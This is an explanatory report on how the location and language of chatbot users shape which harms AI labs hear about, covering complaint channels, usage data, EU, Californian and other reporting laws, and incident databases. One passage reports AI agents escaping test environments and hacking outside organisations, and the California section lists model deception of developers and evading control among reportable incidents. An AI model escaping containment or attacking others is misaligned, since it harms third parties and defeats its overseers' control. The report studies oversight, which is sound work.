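# How the location of AI users affects which harms AI companies notice

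## How a harm reaches the people who can fix it

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train large AI models and offer them to the public. People in most countries use the labs' chatbots, which sometimes harm them, for example by giving wrong medical advice or encouraging someone who is thinking of suicide. A lab learns of such harms through reporting channels, the routes by which news of a harm reaches someone able to change the product. These include complaints, user ratings, news stories, lawsuits, regulators, testers and software that scans conversations. The channels work better in some countries and languages than in others, and a growing share of users live where few laws require a lab to report anything. Where a harm happens may therefore affect whether the lab hears of it, and perhaps whether the lab fixes it.

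### A wrong dose in Hausa

In a hypothetical case, a mother in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks a chatbot in Hausa how much paracetamol syrup to give her feverish two-year-old son. The syrup comes in more than one strength, and the chatbot tells her how many spoonfuls to give of a weaker syrup than hers. For several days the child gets about twice the right dose. The drug damages his liver, and he starts vomiting and becomes listless.

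Unless the lab's own software catches the mistake, nobody there can act until someone complains, and the mother may never do so. She first has to recognise that the medicine is the problem. Malaria is common in Kano and also causes fever and vomiting, so the family has a ready explanation. Sociologists of law call this step "naming", a term from *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), who divided complaining into naming an injury, blaming someone for it and claiming a remedy. In one of their examples, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, with a claim to compensation, only once they stopped doing so. Felstiner and colleagues thought that naming might be the critical step, because the amount of disputing in a society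 may depend more on what people perceive as an injury than on anything they decide later.

Even if a nurse asks about the dose and the mother learns what happened, she still has to connect it to the AI. She could just as easily blame herself, the pharmacist or the label on the bottle. If she asked her question through a local health app, she may never have heard of the lab whose model wrote the answer, and any complaint she makes goes to the app's owner. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signs of an AI incident are often spread across cloud providers, downstream developers and the apps that build on a model, so no single company sees all of them.

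The mother then needs somewhere to complain. In ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users to tap the thumbs-down under the answer, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". But she has to know that the report goes to a person, and believe that this person would care. Many people with a grievance tell their friends about it and go no further. Felstiner and colleagues argued that most grievances are lost at these early stages, and that a person's social position helps determine who gets past them.

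A user's complaint has to be in a language that someone at the AI company reads. In *How can I contact support?*, OpenAI promises to continue in the user's preferred language "when it is supported" and otherwise in English. Chatbots can often respond in languages that their makers' help pages don't cover. For example, the Malay address of OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* shows a notice in Malay that no Malay version exists yet, followed by the instructions in English.

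The lab's staff then have to rank the complaint against all the others, and a single bad answer does not rank high. As Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, one person's bad experience need not mean that the system has a fault. Many similar reports are much better evidence. If few Hausa speakers complain, the lab will rarely have that evidence for a fault that affects them.

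Next, an engineer has to reproduce the fault. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic gives an email address for safety problems and asks for "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user is, but most of the reporting systems the researchers examined collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so an engineer who pastes in the mother's question may get the correct dose, conclude that a newer version has solved the problem, and close the report. If nobody on the team reads Hausa, they have to rely on a machine translation, which may have dropped an important detail, such as the strength of the syrup.

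The last step is the safety fix, a change that a lab makes to a model, filter, product feature or policy to reduce a harm. The lab might train the model to ask which syrup the parent has, add a link to a dosing chart, or block the model from giving doses for small children. Any of these can go wrong. For example, training on English examples may leave the Hausa answers unchanged, and a crude block would turn away parents whose questions the model answers well.

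### The channels and what they cost

Any user can make an in-app report, which takes a minute or two. A bare thumbs-down takes a second but carries almost no information, since a user can give the same rating to a wrong dose and a dull joke. Fuller reports take more effort. *How can I report harmful or illegal content*, from the French lab Mistral AI, requires a category and the full web address of the offending content, and also requests a description. Users may also have to give up some privacy. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI faults, run by labs, security bodies and public databases, and only three accepted anonymous reports.

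People can get press coverage only if their story interests a journalist, and those who come forward give up time and usually some privacy. Editors also use news reports as the main source for incident databases, which are public catalogues of AI harms. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), three of these databases rely heavily on English-language sources, favour sudden, alarming events, and get information about victims only through third parties. Dai and colleagues point out that social media similarly brings up problems that can go viral, while a fault that affects a small group of users and isn't funny may never spread.

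Courts can force a lab to address a harm, but legal action is much more expensive. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, ordinary ChatGPT users come under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). These require a user to take disputes to private arbitration or a small-claims court, unless she opts out of arbitration within thirty days of opening her account. She also gives up the right to join a class action. California law governs the case, and the arbitrator is a retired judge or a lawyer with a California licence, though hearings take place by video where possible. As far as local law allows, OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of one hundred dollars or what the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months. The mother in Kano has a free account, so her cap would be a hundred dollars, and a Nigerian lawyer seems unlikely to take a case for that amount.

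A regulator can press an AI lab to fix a harm on a user's behalf, if the user's country has one with the power to do so. A lightly regulated market is a country where no binding rule requires an AI lab to report, investigate or remedy harms to users there. Nigeria fits this description. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found no provision there for reporting serious AI incidents. But lightly regulated markets vary. Australia also has no binding rule that makes labs report serious AI incidents, but it does have online-safety rules that labs must follow. Its eSafety Commissioner investigates users' complaints at no charge and has legal powers over most online services. In *Report a concern*, a page written to comply with an Australian standard, Anthropic directs users to the Commissioner as well as to the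 thumbs-down button.

Outside researchers can look for harms that no victim has reported. They need skill, time, money and some tolerance for legal risk, because OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures. Some labs invite such work through programmes that reward people for finding faults, though many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know of the existing routes. Poorer countries have fewer people who could do this work. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on the Global South, describes them as few and likely to remain so until someone creates work for them by requiring audits. It treats the lack of a requirement as a bigger obstacle than any lack of methods.

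In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that the lab can correct the fault. This requires no effort from users, but they cannot start it. The lab chooses the testers, which in practice also determines the languages and topics they test. Dai and colleagues note that red-teaming usually draws on groups that the organisers define in advance, and often takes place before the product is released. To find a fault in a model's answers about children's medicines in Hausa, someone would have to think of testing for it and find a tester who could do it.

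Automated monitoring is the only channel that requires neither a complaint nor a tester, though it reduces users' privacy. Its main tool is the moderation classifier, a program that labels text or images as harmful or harmless. A classifier built on a language model is called a guard model. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that the company runs such tools on what users type and upload and on the model's replies. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes similar detection models, along with filters that can block a reply.

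A classifier can flag harmless speech as harmful (over-flagging) or fail to recognise or stop real harm (under-protection). Both errors are a particular worry in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training. Hausa is low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers. The mother's conversation would be difficult to catch in any language, because it consists of a polite question and a confident answer, and only someone who knows children's doses and can see the bottle would notice the error. Sidhu and colleagues accept that automated detection is necessary but judge it insufficient, since some harms, especially diffuse ones, come to light only when the people affected report them.

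### Reports and prevalence

The prevalence of a harm is how often it occurs, whether or not anyone reports it. The reporting rate is the share of harms that produce a report. It is easy to slide from one to the other. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents mixes together how much people use a system, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely a harm is to get into the record. Roughly, then:

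reports = amount of use × harms per use × reporting rate

If a lab has received no complaints about its AI's medical advice in Hausa, the advice may be good, few people may be using the AI in Hausa, or almost none of those who get bad advice may be reporting it. The lab cannot tell which from the number of complaints alone.

Asking people directly is the obvious remedy, but Felstiner and colleagues saw a problem with it long before chatbots existed. To learn how many injured people fail to notice their injury, a researcher has to ask about symptoms, and the questions make some of them notice. They also warned that making the late steps easier, for instance by waiving court fees, may chiefly benefit people who have already named their injury and found someone to blame. By the same reasoning, a complaint form in Hausa would be welcome, but its first users would probably be the people in Kano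 who already suspect the chatbot, and families who blame malaria would still see no reason to use it.

### Noticing and fixing

The location of users may affect which harms labs notice, and that may in turn affect which harms they fix, but one effect can occur without the other. A lab might hear nothing from Kano about a fault and still correct it because parents in Ohio ran into the same one. It might also know that its Hausa answers are poor and put off improving them because the market is small.

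A user's location combines several factors, including language and law, that don't always go together. A Nigerian who writes to a chatbot in English has no language problem but still lives in a lightly regulated market. A Hausa speaker in Berlin is protected by European law but relies on the same weak classifier as Hausa speakers in Kano. Evidence about language is therefore not necessarily evidence about law, or vice versa.

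There are good reasons to expect that users' location matters little, since the labs hold the transcripts. Dai and colleagues point out that the company behind a system has the fullest information about it and can change it directly, whereas an outside body has little beyond the reports people send in. In principle, software could search every Hausa conversation for children's medicine doses before any Hausa speaker complained. A lab can also ship one model worldwide, so that a correction prompted by a complaint in Ohio reaches users in Kano in the same update. The effects of regulation might spread the same way. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that labs which sign the code will find it too expensive to make a different model for each market. On this view, users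 in lightly regulated markets benefit from complaints and laws elsewhere, and lose little if they don't complain themselves.

Much of that depends on facts that researchers can check. The software would have to recognise harm about as well in Hausa as in English. The harm would also have to show in the conversation, and it might not if the mother ended by thanking the assistant. The fault would have to turn up in places where people complain, which is likely for a general confusion about syrup strengths and unlikely for a misreading of a Hausa number word. A correction that engineers developed on English examples would have to work in other languages, and the lab would have to act on what it found. Dai and colleagues warn that a company evaluating its own product may narrow the evaluation, perhaps without meaning to, or ignore the result.

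## Where the users are and where the law requires reports

People who worry about location often start from the claim that the heaviest users of AI live in lightly regulated markets. How accurate this is depends on whether "heaviest" refers to the countries with the most users in total, the most use per head or the fastest growth.

The total amount of chatbot use in a country affects how many people there come to harm. If chatbots make mistakes equally often everywhere, they will suggest about twice as many wrong medicine doses in a country with twice as much use. Use per person probably has more effect on whether anyone there notices. Where a third of adults use chatbots, many doctors and journalists will be among them, and they are better placed than most to recognise a bad answer and draw attention to it. Harms are likely to increase where use is growing.

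### Total users

India, ChatGPT's largest market, gives the claim some support when measured by total users. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that India had more than 100 million weekly users, second to the United States. India was still second in late June, when *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Prabhjeet Singh would run OpenAI's Indian business. By November India had more weekly users than any other country and twice as many as in January, Singh told *The Economic Times*, though he gave no figure for either month (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). If the January number was close to 100 million, India now has about 200 million weekly users. OpenAI counts more than a billion ChatGPT users worldwide, so between a sixth and a fifth of them may live in India.

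Many of these users pay nothing, and Singh also said it was difficult to turn Indian usage into subscriptions. According to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI launched a plan in India for less than five dollars a month in August 2025, then gave a free year of it to Indians who signed up from that November. A lab that ranked faults by the revenue at stake would give Indian faults less weight than the number of users suggests. But the size of the market also gives OpenAI reasons to pay attention. Singh said the company was concentrating on Hindi and regional languages, since most of India doesn't mainly use English, and in February OpenAI announced plans for offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru.

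India also ranks high for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second to the United States, according to an Anthropic brief on India. The next three countries were Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Anthropic, 2026), all of them rich.

Indians use ChatGPT and Claude for different things, which affects what OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from their transcripts. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of messages from individual accounts had nothing to do with work. A little over 35% of those were requests for practical guidance, so more than a fifth of all messages from these accounts were requests for advice about people's own lives. On Claude, about 45% of the Indian tasks that Anthropic could match to an occupation were software tasks, the highest share of any country, and over half of Indian use came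 from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi. OpenAI is much more likely than Anthropic to receive a parent's question about paracetamol. Anthropic's Indian transcripts contain a lot of debugging, and a programmer whose code fails usually finds out quickly and can often say why.

### Use per head

On use per head, the claim looks wrong. Anthropic publishes an index that compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population:

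usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country with an index of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its population. Denmark's index is 2.1, so Danes use it about twice as much as that. India had 5.8% of use but has roughly a fifth of the working-age population, which gives it an index of about 0.28. It ranked 101st of the 116 countries with enough data, below Singapore and Malaysia. Anthropic concludes that India's second place in total use reflects the size of its population.

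Claude use per person closely tracks income across countries, so the places where it is highest are mostly rich. One of them, Denmark, is in the European Union, where the law imposes a fairly broad duty to report AI harms.

OpenAI's announcements include no such index for India, but a rough calculation suggests a similar pattern. In February, India had a little over 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, about 7% of its population of more than 1.4 billion. The United States had more users than India and has about 340 million people, so at least 29% of its population used ChatGPT weekly. Even if India's share has since doubled, it is only about half of that American minimum.

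The two companies report different findings on whether poorer countries are catching up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published with the company's first country-by-country data, reports that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than in other regions between the first and second quarters of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most places in a ranking of messages per person. Anthropic compared August with November 2025 and found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away.

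Both could be right, since they cover different products and months. OpenAI's ranking is also a weak measure of whether the gap is closing. A country can climb ten places by overtaking countries with slightly more use, while those at the top move further ahead in messages per person. OpenAI's map also highlights Australia, Austria and Italy, so the gains were not confined to poor or lightly regulated places.

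### Growth and language

The claim is better supported for growth. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the number of weekly users has grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. But this growth is relative to each region's starting point, and some regions started with very few users, so fast growth in Africa doesn't mean that most new users are there. Suppose a small market grows from 10,000 users to a million while a large one grows from 20 million to 100 million. The small market has grown a hundredfold and the large one fivefold, but the large market has gained about eighty times as many users.

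OpenAI also found that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. Those who write in Spanish, the largest group after English, include users in Madrid, whom European law protects, as well as users in Lima. The finding therefore doesn't show that most users live beyond the reach of regulators, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this.

The finding does bear on whether labs can understand what their users tell them, but the difficulty depends on the language. The largest languages after Spanish are Portuguese and Arabic, and a lab can find plenty of text and staff for all three. Both are harder to find for Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, the languages whose share of users has risen most in percentage terms. OpenAI limited that comparison to languages with at least a million active users, so it would have missed any smaller language that was growing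 faster.

### What the companies' figures leave out

OpenAI's published usage data, called Signals, cover only the plans that individuals sign up for. They omit business plans and the apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If the mother in Kano had asked her question through a local health app, the data would not include her. India is among the top five countries for developers' use of OpenAI's models, so the data may omit a substantial share of use there.

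The June analysis also excludes users under 18, who are central to the lawsuits that several US states have brought against OpenAI. In India, people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all ChatGPT messages, compared with about a third worldwide, and some people under 18 there probably use it too. The age figures for India rely on the ages users declare, so children who lie about their age count as adults.

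When OpenAI compares languages, it assigns each user one primary language, the one they use in the most messages. Someone in Delhi who writes to ChatGPT about work in English and about family troubles in Hindi may therefore count as an English speaker, even though the messages most likely to involve personal harm are in Hindi.

Anthropic's figures come from a sample of about a million conversations over eight days in November 2025. The company infers each user's country from their internet address, so it misplaces anyone using a VPN to appear to be in another country. It ranks only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. This sensibly limits noise, but it leaves out the countries where Anthropic has the least information about its users, and probably some where a harm would be hardest to notice.

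These releases can show that Indians send a great many messages asking for advice, but none of them measures harms, such as how often the advice is bad.

### The European Union's duty to report

The EU's AI Act has the broadest of the reporting duties compared here. Article 55 covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models. These companies must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. Article 73 contains a separate duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which the European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance.

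Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised much of this wording as vague, but the definition clearly covers ordinary accidents. For example, if a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a medicine and a child who took it suffered liver damage, that would be serious harm to health.

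The deadlines are in Commitment 9 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). A lab that signs the code promises to send a first report within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The first report describes the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and the company's response. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. To encourage candour, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing,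 according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signing the code is voluntary, but a lab that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show that it complies in some other way.

The reporting deadline starts to run only when the lab learns that its model was involved. This is a serious limit, because the lab can't report harms it never hears about. For example, if the family in Kano blames malaria, OpenAI has nothing to report to the EU.

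The code partly addresses this. Signatories promise to review police reports, news stories, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. However, Commitment 9 sets no minimum for the countries or languages a lab must search. The list of information for each report also omits the victim's country and the language of the conversation, though a lab might include them in its description of the victim. Without them, the AI Office would struggle to tell whether reports were coming from only a few places.

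A 2026 amendment ties reports more closely to fixes for one kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if the company lacks adequate safeguards, which must include correcting misuse that people report. A company that ignores a complaint about a fake nude image therefore risks breaching the ban. Article 55 has no equivalent for a complaint about a wrong dose. It requires the lab to report "possible corrective measures", which is a weaker demand.

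### Harm outside the Union

The European texts do not explicitly address whether a death in Nigeria must be reported. Neither Article 55's reporting clause nor Commitment 9's deadlines have a territorial limit, and the definition of a serious incident refers to the death of "a person", without requiring that the person be in Europe. Under a literal reading, a lab that offers its model in the EU and learns that the model contributed to a death in Nigeria has ten days to tell the AI Office.

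A lab that preferred not to report could still reasonably argue that the reporting duty exists to protect Europeans, and that harm elsewhere matters only if it could recur in Europe. The same article requires companies to assess systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, concerns risks with "a significant impact on the Union market".

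The literal reading seems stronger the more the fault lies in the model itself. A model that confuses syrup strengths could hurt a child in Lyon next month, so the AI Office would have reason to want the report from Kano. A fault that appears only in Hausa would affect few people in the Union, so the territorial argument would do the most damage there.

The Commission made its first inquiries under these rules in October 2026, when it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.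 Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites people familiar with the inquiry who said the Commission had asked whether the hacks hit any organisations based in the EU. So the Commission has some interest in where the victims are, although it may be asking only to learn which national authorities to involve.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its case may fail because the Act exempts research and both sets of hacks happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the hacks. Stanciuc's report includes the counterargument that the hacks could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

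The inquiries are weak evidence about whether regulators would act on harms to ordinary users, such as a pattern of bad medical answers. The companies discovered and disclosed these incidents themselves, the victims included a well-known technology firm, and hacking by AI agents makes headlines everywhere.

### California's narrower duty

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the state became a test bed "in the absence of federal action". The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death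 or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines look similar to the European ones, but they apply to far fewer events. A critical safety incident has to be one of the following:

- a theft of, or tampering with, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- a loss of control of the model that causes death or injury
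- deception by the model against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

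The definition would not cover the wrong dose in Kano, or the same mistake in Los Angeles, because bad medical advice is not on the list, however many people it hurts. Even the hacks that prompted the Commission's inquiries would probably fall outside it, unless they caused injuries or enormous losses, or the models had deceived their developers in the way the law describes.

The definition in SB 53 does not require the victim to be in California or the United States, so a catastrophe in Lagos would seem to count. Most harms are therefore excluded for reasons other than location. The Office of Emergency Services also runs a reporting portal that is open to members of the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law does not restrict where they live.

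People elsewhere would learn little from these reports, though. The codified text on Counsel Stack exempts the reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

SB 53 also requires a company releasing a new frontier model to publish the languages the model supports and a way for people to contact the company, which could help users abroad. A Hausa speaker could check whether the company lists Hausa as supported. If it does, she would have grounds to complain about poor answers. But the provision doesn't require the company to answer her, or to accept messages in the languages it lists.

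California's reporting rule thus does almost nothing for an American harmed by a chatbot in an ordinary way. She may still be better off than the mother in Kano, because the United States has a large press, lawyers who take cases for a share of the winnings, and state attorneys general willing to sue. These account for much more of the difference between the United States and Nigeria than any duty to report does.

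### India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria

All of these countries have binding rules that apply to foreign technology companies, but the rules mostly concern hacked computers, leaked data and forbidden content. A chatbot's bad advice to its user usually involves none of these.

India gives companies six hours to report a wide range of cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, under directions issued in 2022 by its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In. An Indian firm that discovered an AI agent in its network would have to report sooner than a lab would under the European code. India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries also require a grievance officer to handle users' complaints. Such an officer would help chatbot users, but it is unclear whether a company whose model writes the answers is an intermediary, a term that normally refers to a company carrying other people's words.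 The AI governance guidelines that the government published in November 2025 relied on existing law and voluntary measures.

Brazil's consumer code may already require AI companies to report some harms. The code dates from 1990 and covers services as well as goods. A supplier who learns after launch that a service is dangerous must immediately inform the authorities and consumers. The rule was not written for chatbots, but a lab that discovered its model was regularly giving Brazilian parents the wrong dose would have difficulty arguing that it did not apply. The rule is narrower than Article 55 of the EU AI Act in one respect, because it covers only dangerous services and a single accident might not prove that a service is dangerous. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate also approved an AI bill with a duty to report serious incidents, which then went to the lower house.

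Indonesia requires companies to notify the authorities and the people affected within three days of a personal data breach. Its government can also order online services to remove prohibited content and block those that don't comply, as it did temporarily with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Blocking gets a lab's attention very quickly, but it is a crude measure suited to visible public scandals, and the government first has to learn of the harm some other way.

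Nigeria fits the label best. It has no duty to report serious AI incidents, but its 2023 data protection law requires companies to report serious data breaches within 72 hours. Its consumer protection agency fined Meta 220 million dollars in 2024 over the handling of Nigerians' data, mainly on WhatsApp, which shows that it can take on a large foreign company. The agency could act if it had evidence that a chatbot was harming children, but no rule requires companies to give it that evidence.

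The original claim therefore needs two changes. Many of the heaviest users per head live in rich countries, and some of those countries, including the United States, require little or no reporting of ordinary harms. Of the markets in the table below, only the EU has a reporting duty that clearly covers a case where one child is given the wrong dose, and the lab can report such a case only if it finds out about it.

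| Market | Use | Main reporting duties relevant to AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most Claude use; second to India in ChatGPT users | California: a few kinds of extreme incident, within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| European Union | Varies by country; Denmark's Claude index is 2.1 | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| India | Most ChatGPT users; Claude index of about 0.28 | Cyber incidents, within six hours |
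| Brazil | Portuguese is among ChatGPT's three largest languages after English | Dangerous products and services, immediately; possibly includes chatbots |
| Indonesia | Part of Asia, where ChatGPT use has grown fast from a low base | Personal data breaches, within three days |
| Nigeria | Part of Africa, where ChatGPT use has grown fast from a low base | Serious personal data breaches, within 72 hours |

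## What public incident databases record and miss

Labs that sign the EU's code of practice promise to check incident databases for harms involving their models. Two of the main ones are the AI Incident Database, which a small American non-profit runs, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both get nearly all their cases from published news, so a harm that no journalist writes about is unlikely to appear in either. Projects that reuse their data can have the same gaps. For example, the tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

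### How a case gets in

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database through its website, and an editor decides whether to admit it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near miss that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. Harms that have yet to happen go on a separate list of "issues". To be admitted, an incident also needs at least one third-party report, usually a news article.

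The mother in Kano therefore couldn't just write in about the wrong dose. She would first have to realize that the chatbot was at fault, then interest a newspaper or a fact-checking service. Even then, if the database already held a similar case, the editors could file hers under it as a "variant", their term for a harm with the same cause, the same system and a similar result. Paeth and colleagues explain that popular chatbots have so many users that even a rare mistake can affect thousands of them. Grouping variants keeps the catalogue manageable, but it also means that one entry may represent one victim or thousands.

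Very few people do most of this work. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93. Incident numbers had only reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, so Atherton has probably contributed more than half of the incidents. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what he has had time to read.

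Until August 2022, all the reports were in English. That month, McGregor and Varela (2022) announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that the database would accept reports in 133 languages, including Hausa. It would machine-translate them into the website's languages, which were then English and Spanish. McGregor and Varela held off on offering the website in other languages partly because they didn't trust the worst machine translations. They cited a case in which Google Lens turned the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister into an obscene insult.

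The new languages seem to have brought in few reports at first. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the database more than two years later and found that its reports still came almost exclusively from English-language media. Accepting reports in Hausa makes little difference if Hausa-language media don't cover chatbot errors, or if none of their readers have heard of the database.

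The OECD uses software to find its cases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news comes from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes a summary, records the country and helps to merge entries about the same event.

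Automated collection produces far more entries than hand-editing does. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 in the second week of November 2026, and by early December the OECD had added more than 700. The monitor probably also covers more languages than it used to. Before November 2024, the 150,000 articles it processed each day were in English, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. The current description names no languages, but the November entries include a WhatsApp scam in Kocaeli, Turkey, and a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to automated reviews of disability decisions, both of which the English-language press would probably have ignored.

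Many entries do not describe an injury to anyone. Of ten dated 10 November, four were hazards, including a German official's forecast that AI could cost the country 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Country labels can mislead too. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, who helped to build the monitor, searched an earlier version for their own country, Slovenia, and found two entries out of 12,883 (*Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, 2024). One, about Microsoft's carbon emissions, came up because an article had mentioned that Microsoft used more electricity than Slovenia.

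### Africa's share

African countries accounted for about 1.3% of entries in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Most of these cases were deepfakes, scams and fraud.

Iradukunda, whose article appeared on the AI Incident Database's own blog, does not blame the databases, because the editors she describes already scan African news outlets and fact-checking services but cannot list harms that never become public. Few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms, so the ones that come to light tend to be easy to spot, such as a publicly shared deepfake of a president rather than a wrong dose given in a private chat. Less visible harms are sometimes reported, as in a July 2026 report on how the terrorist group Boko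 Haram uses chatbots, but finding them takes a dedicated investigation.

Deepfakes and scams are prominent in records from outside Africa too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 into themes. Scams, political manipulation, sexual images and other misuse of synthetic media made up about half of them. Only 11 were in the group for chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, and at least seven of those happened in the United States or Canada, although India is one of ChatGPT's two largest markets. Six of the 11 involved violent crimes, planned attacks or threats. Police investigating a crime can read a suspect's chat history, which may be how some of these conversations became public, but nobody investigates when a child recovers from what the family took to be malaria, even if a chatbot gave them dangerous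 advice.

Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters in the database as measures of how often harm occurs in a country. For example, 15 of the 120 incidents in the same batch (numbered 1471 to 1590) concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, while three concern Africa, which has more than 1.5 billion. After reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton had searched the local press and worked backwards to find incidents that media elsewhere had missed.

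Earlier in the year Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites and found fake adverts from 2024 and 2025 in which well-known local figures, some of them doctors, appeared to endorse medical products. An English-speaking editor would have no reason to recognise an Albanian emergency physician, for example. Atherton argues that reporting in other languages matters because scammers often use the face of someone local people trust.

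Iradukunda is right that an editor can't record what nobody has published, but journalists in Kosovo had published these stories, and they weren't in the database until someone went looking for them. A similar search in Hausa, Amharic or Swahili might raise Africa's share considerably or find little. Until someone tries, it is hard to tell how much of the gap exists because African media don't cover AI harms and how much because editors haven't seen the coverage.

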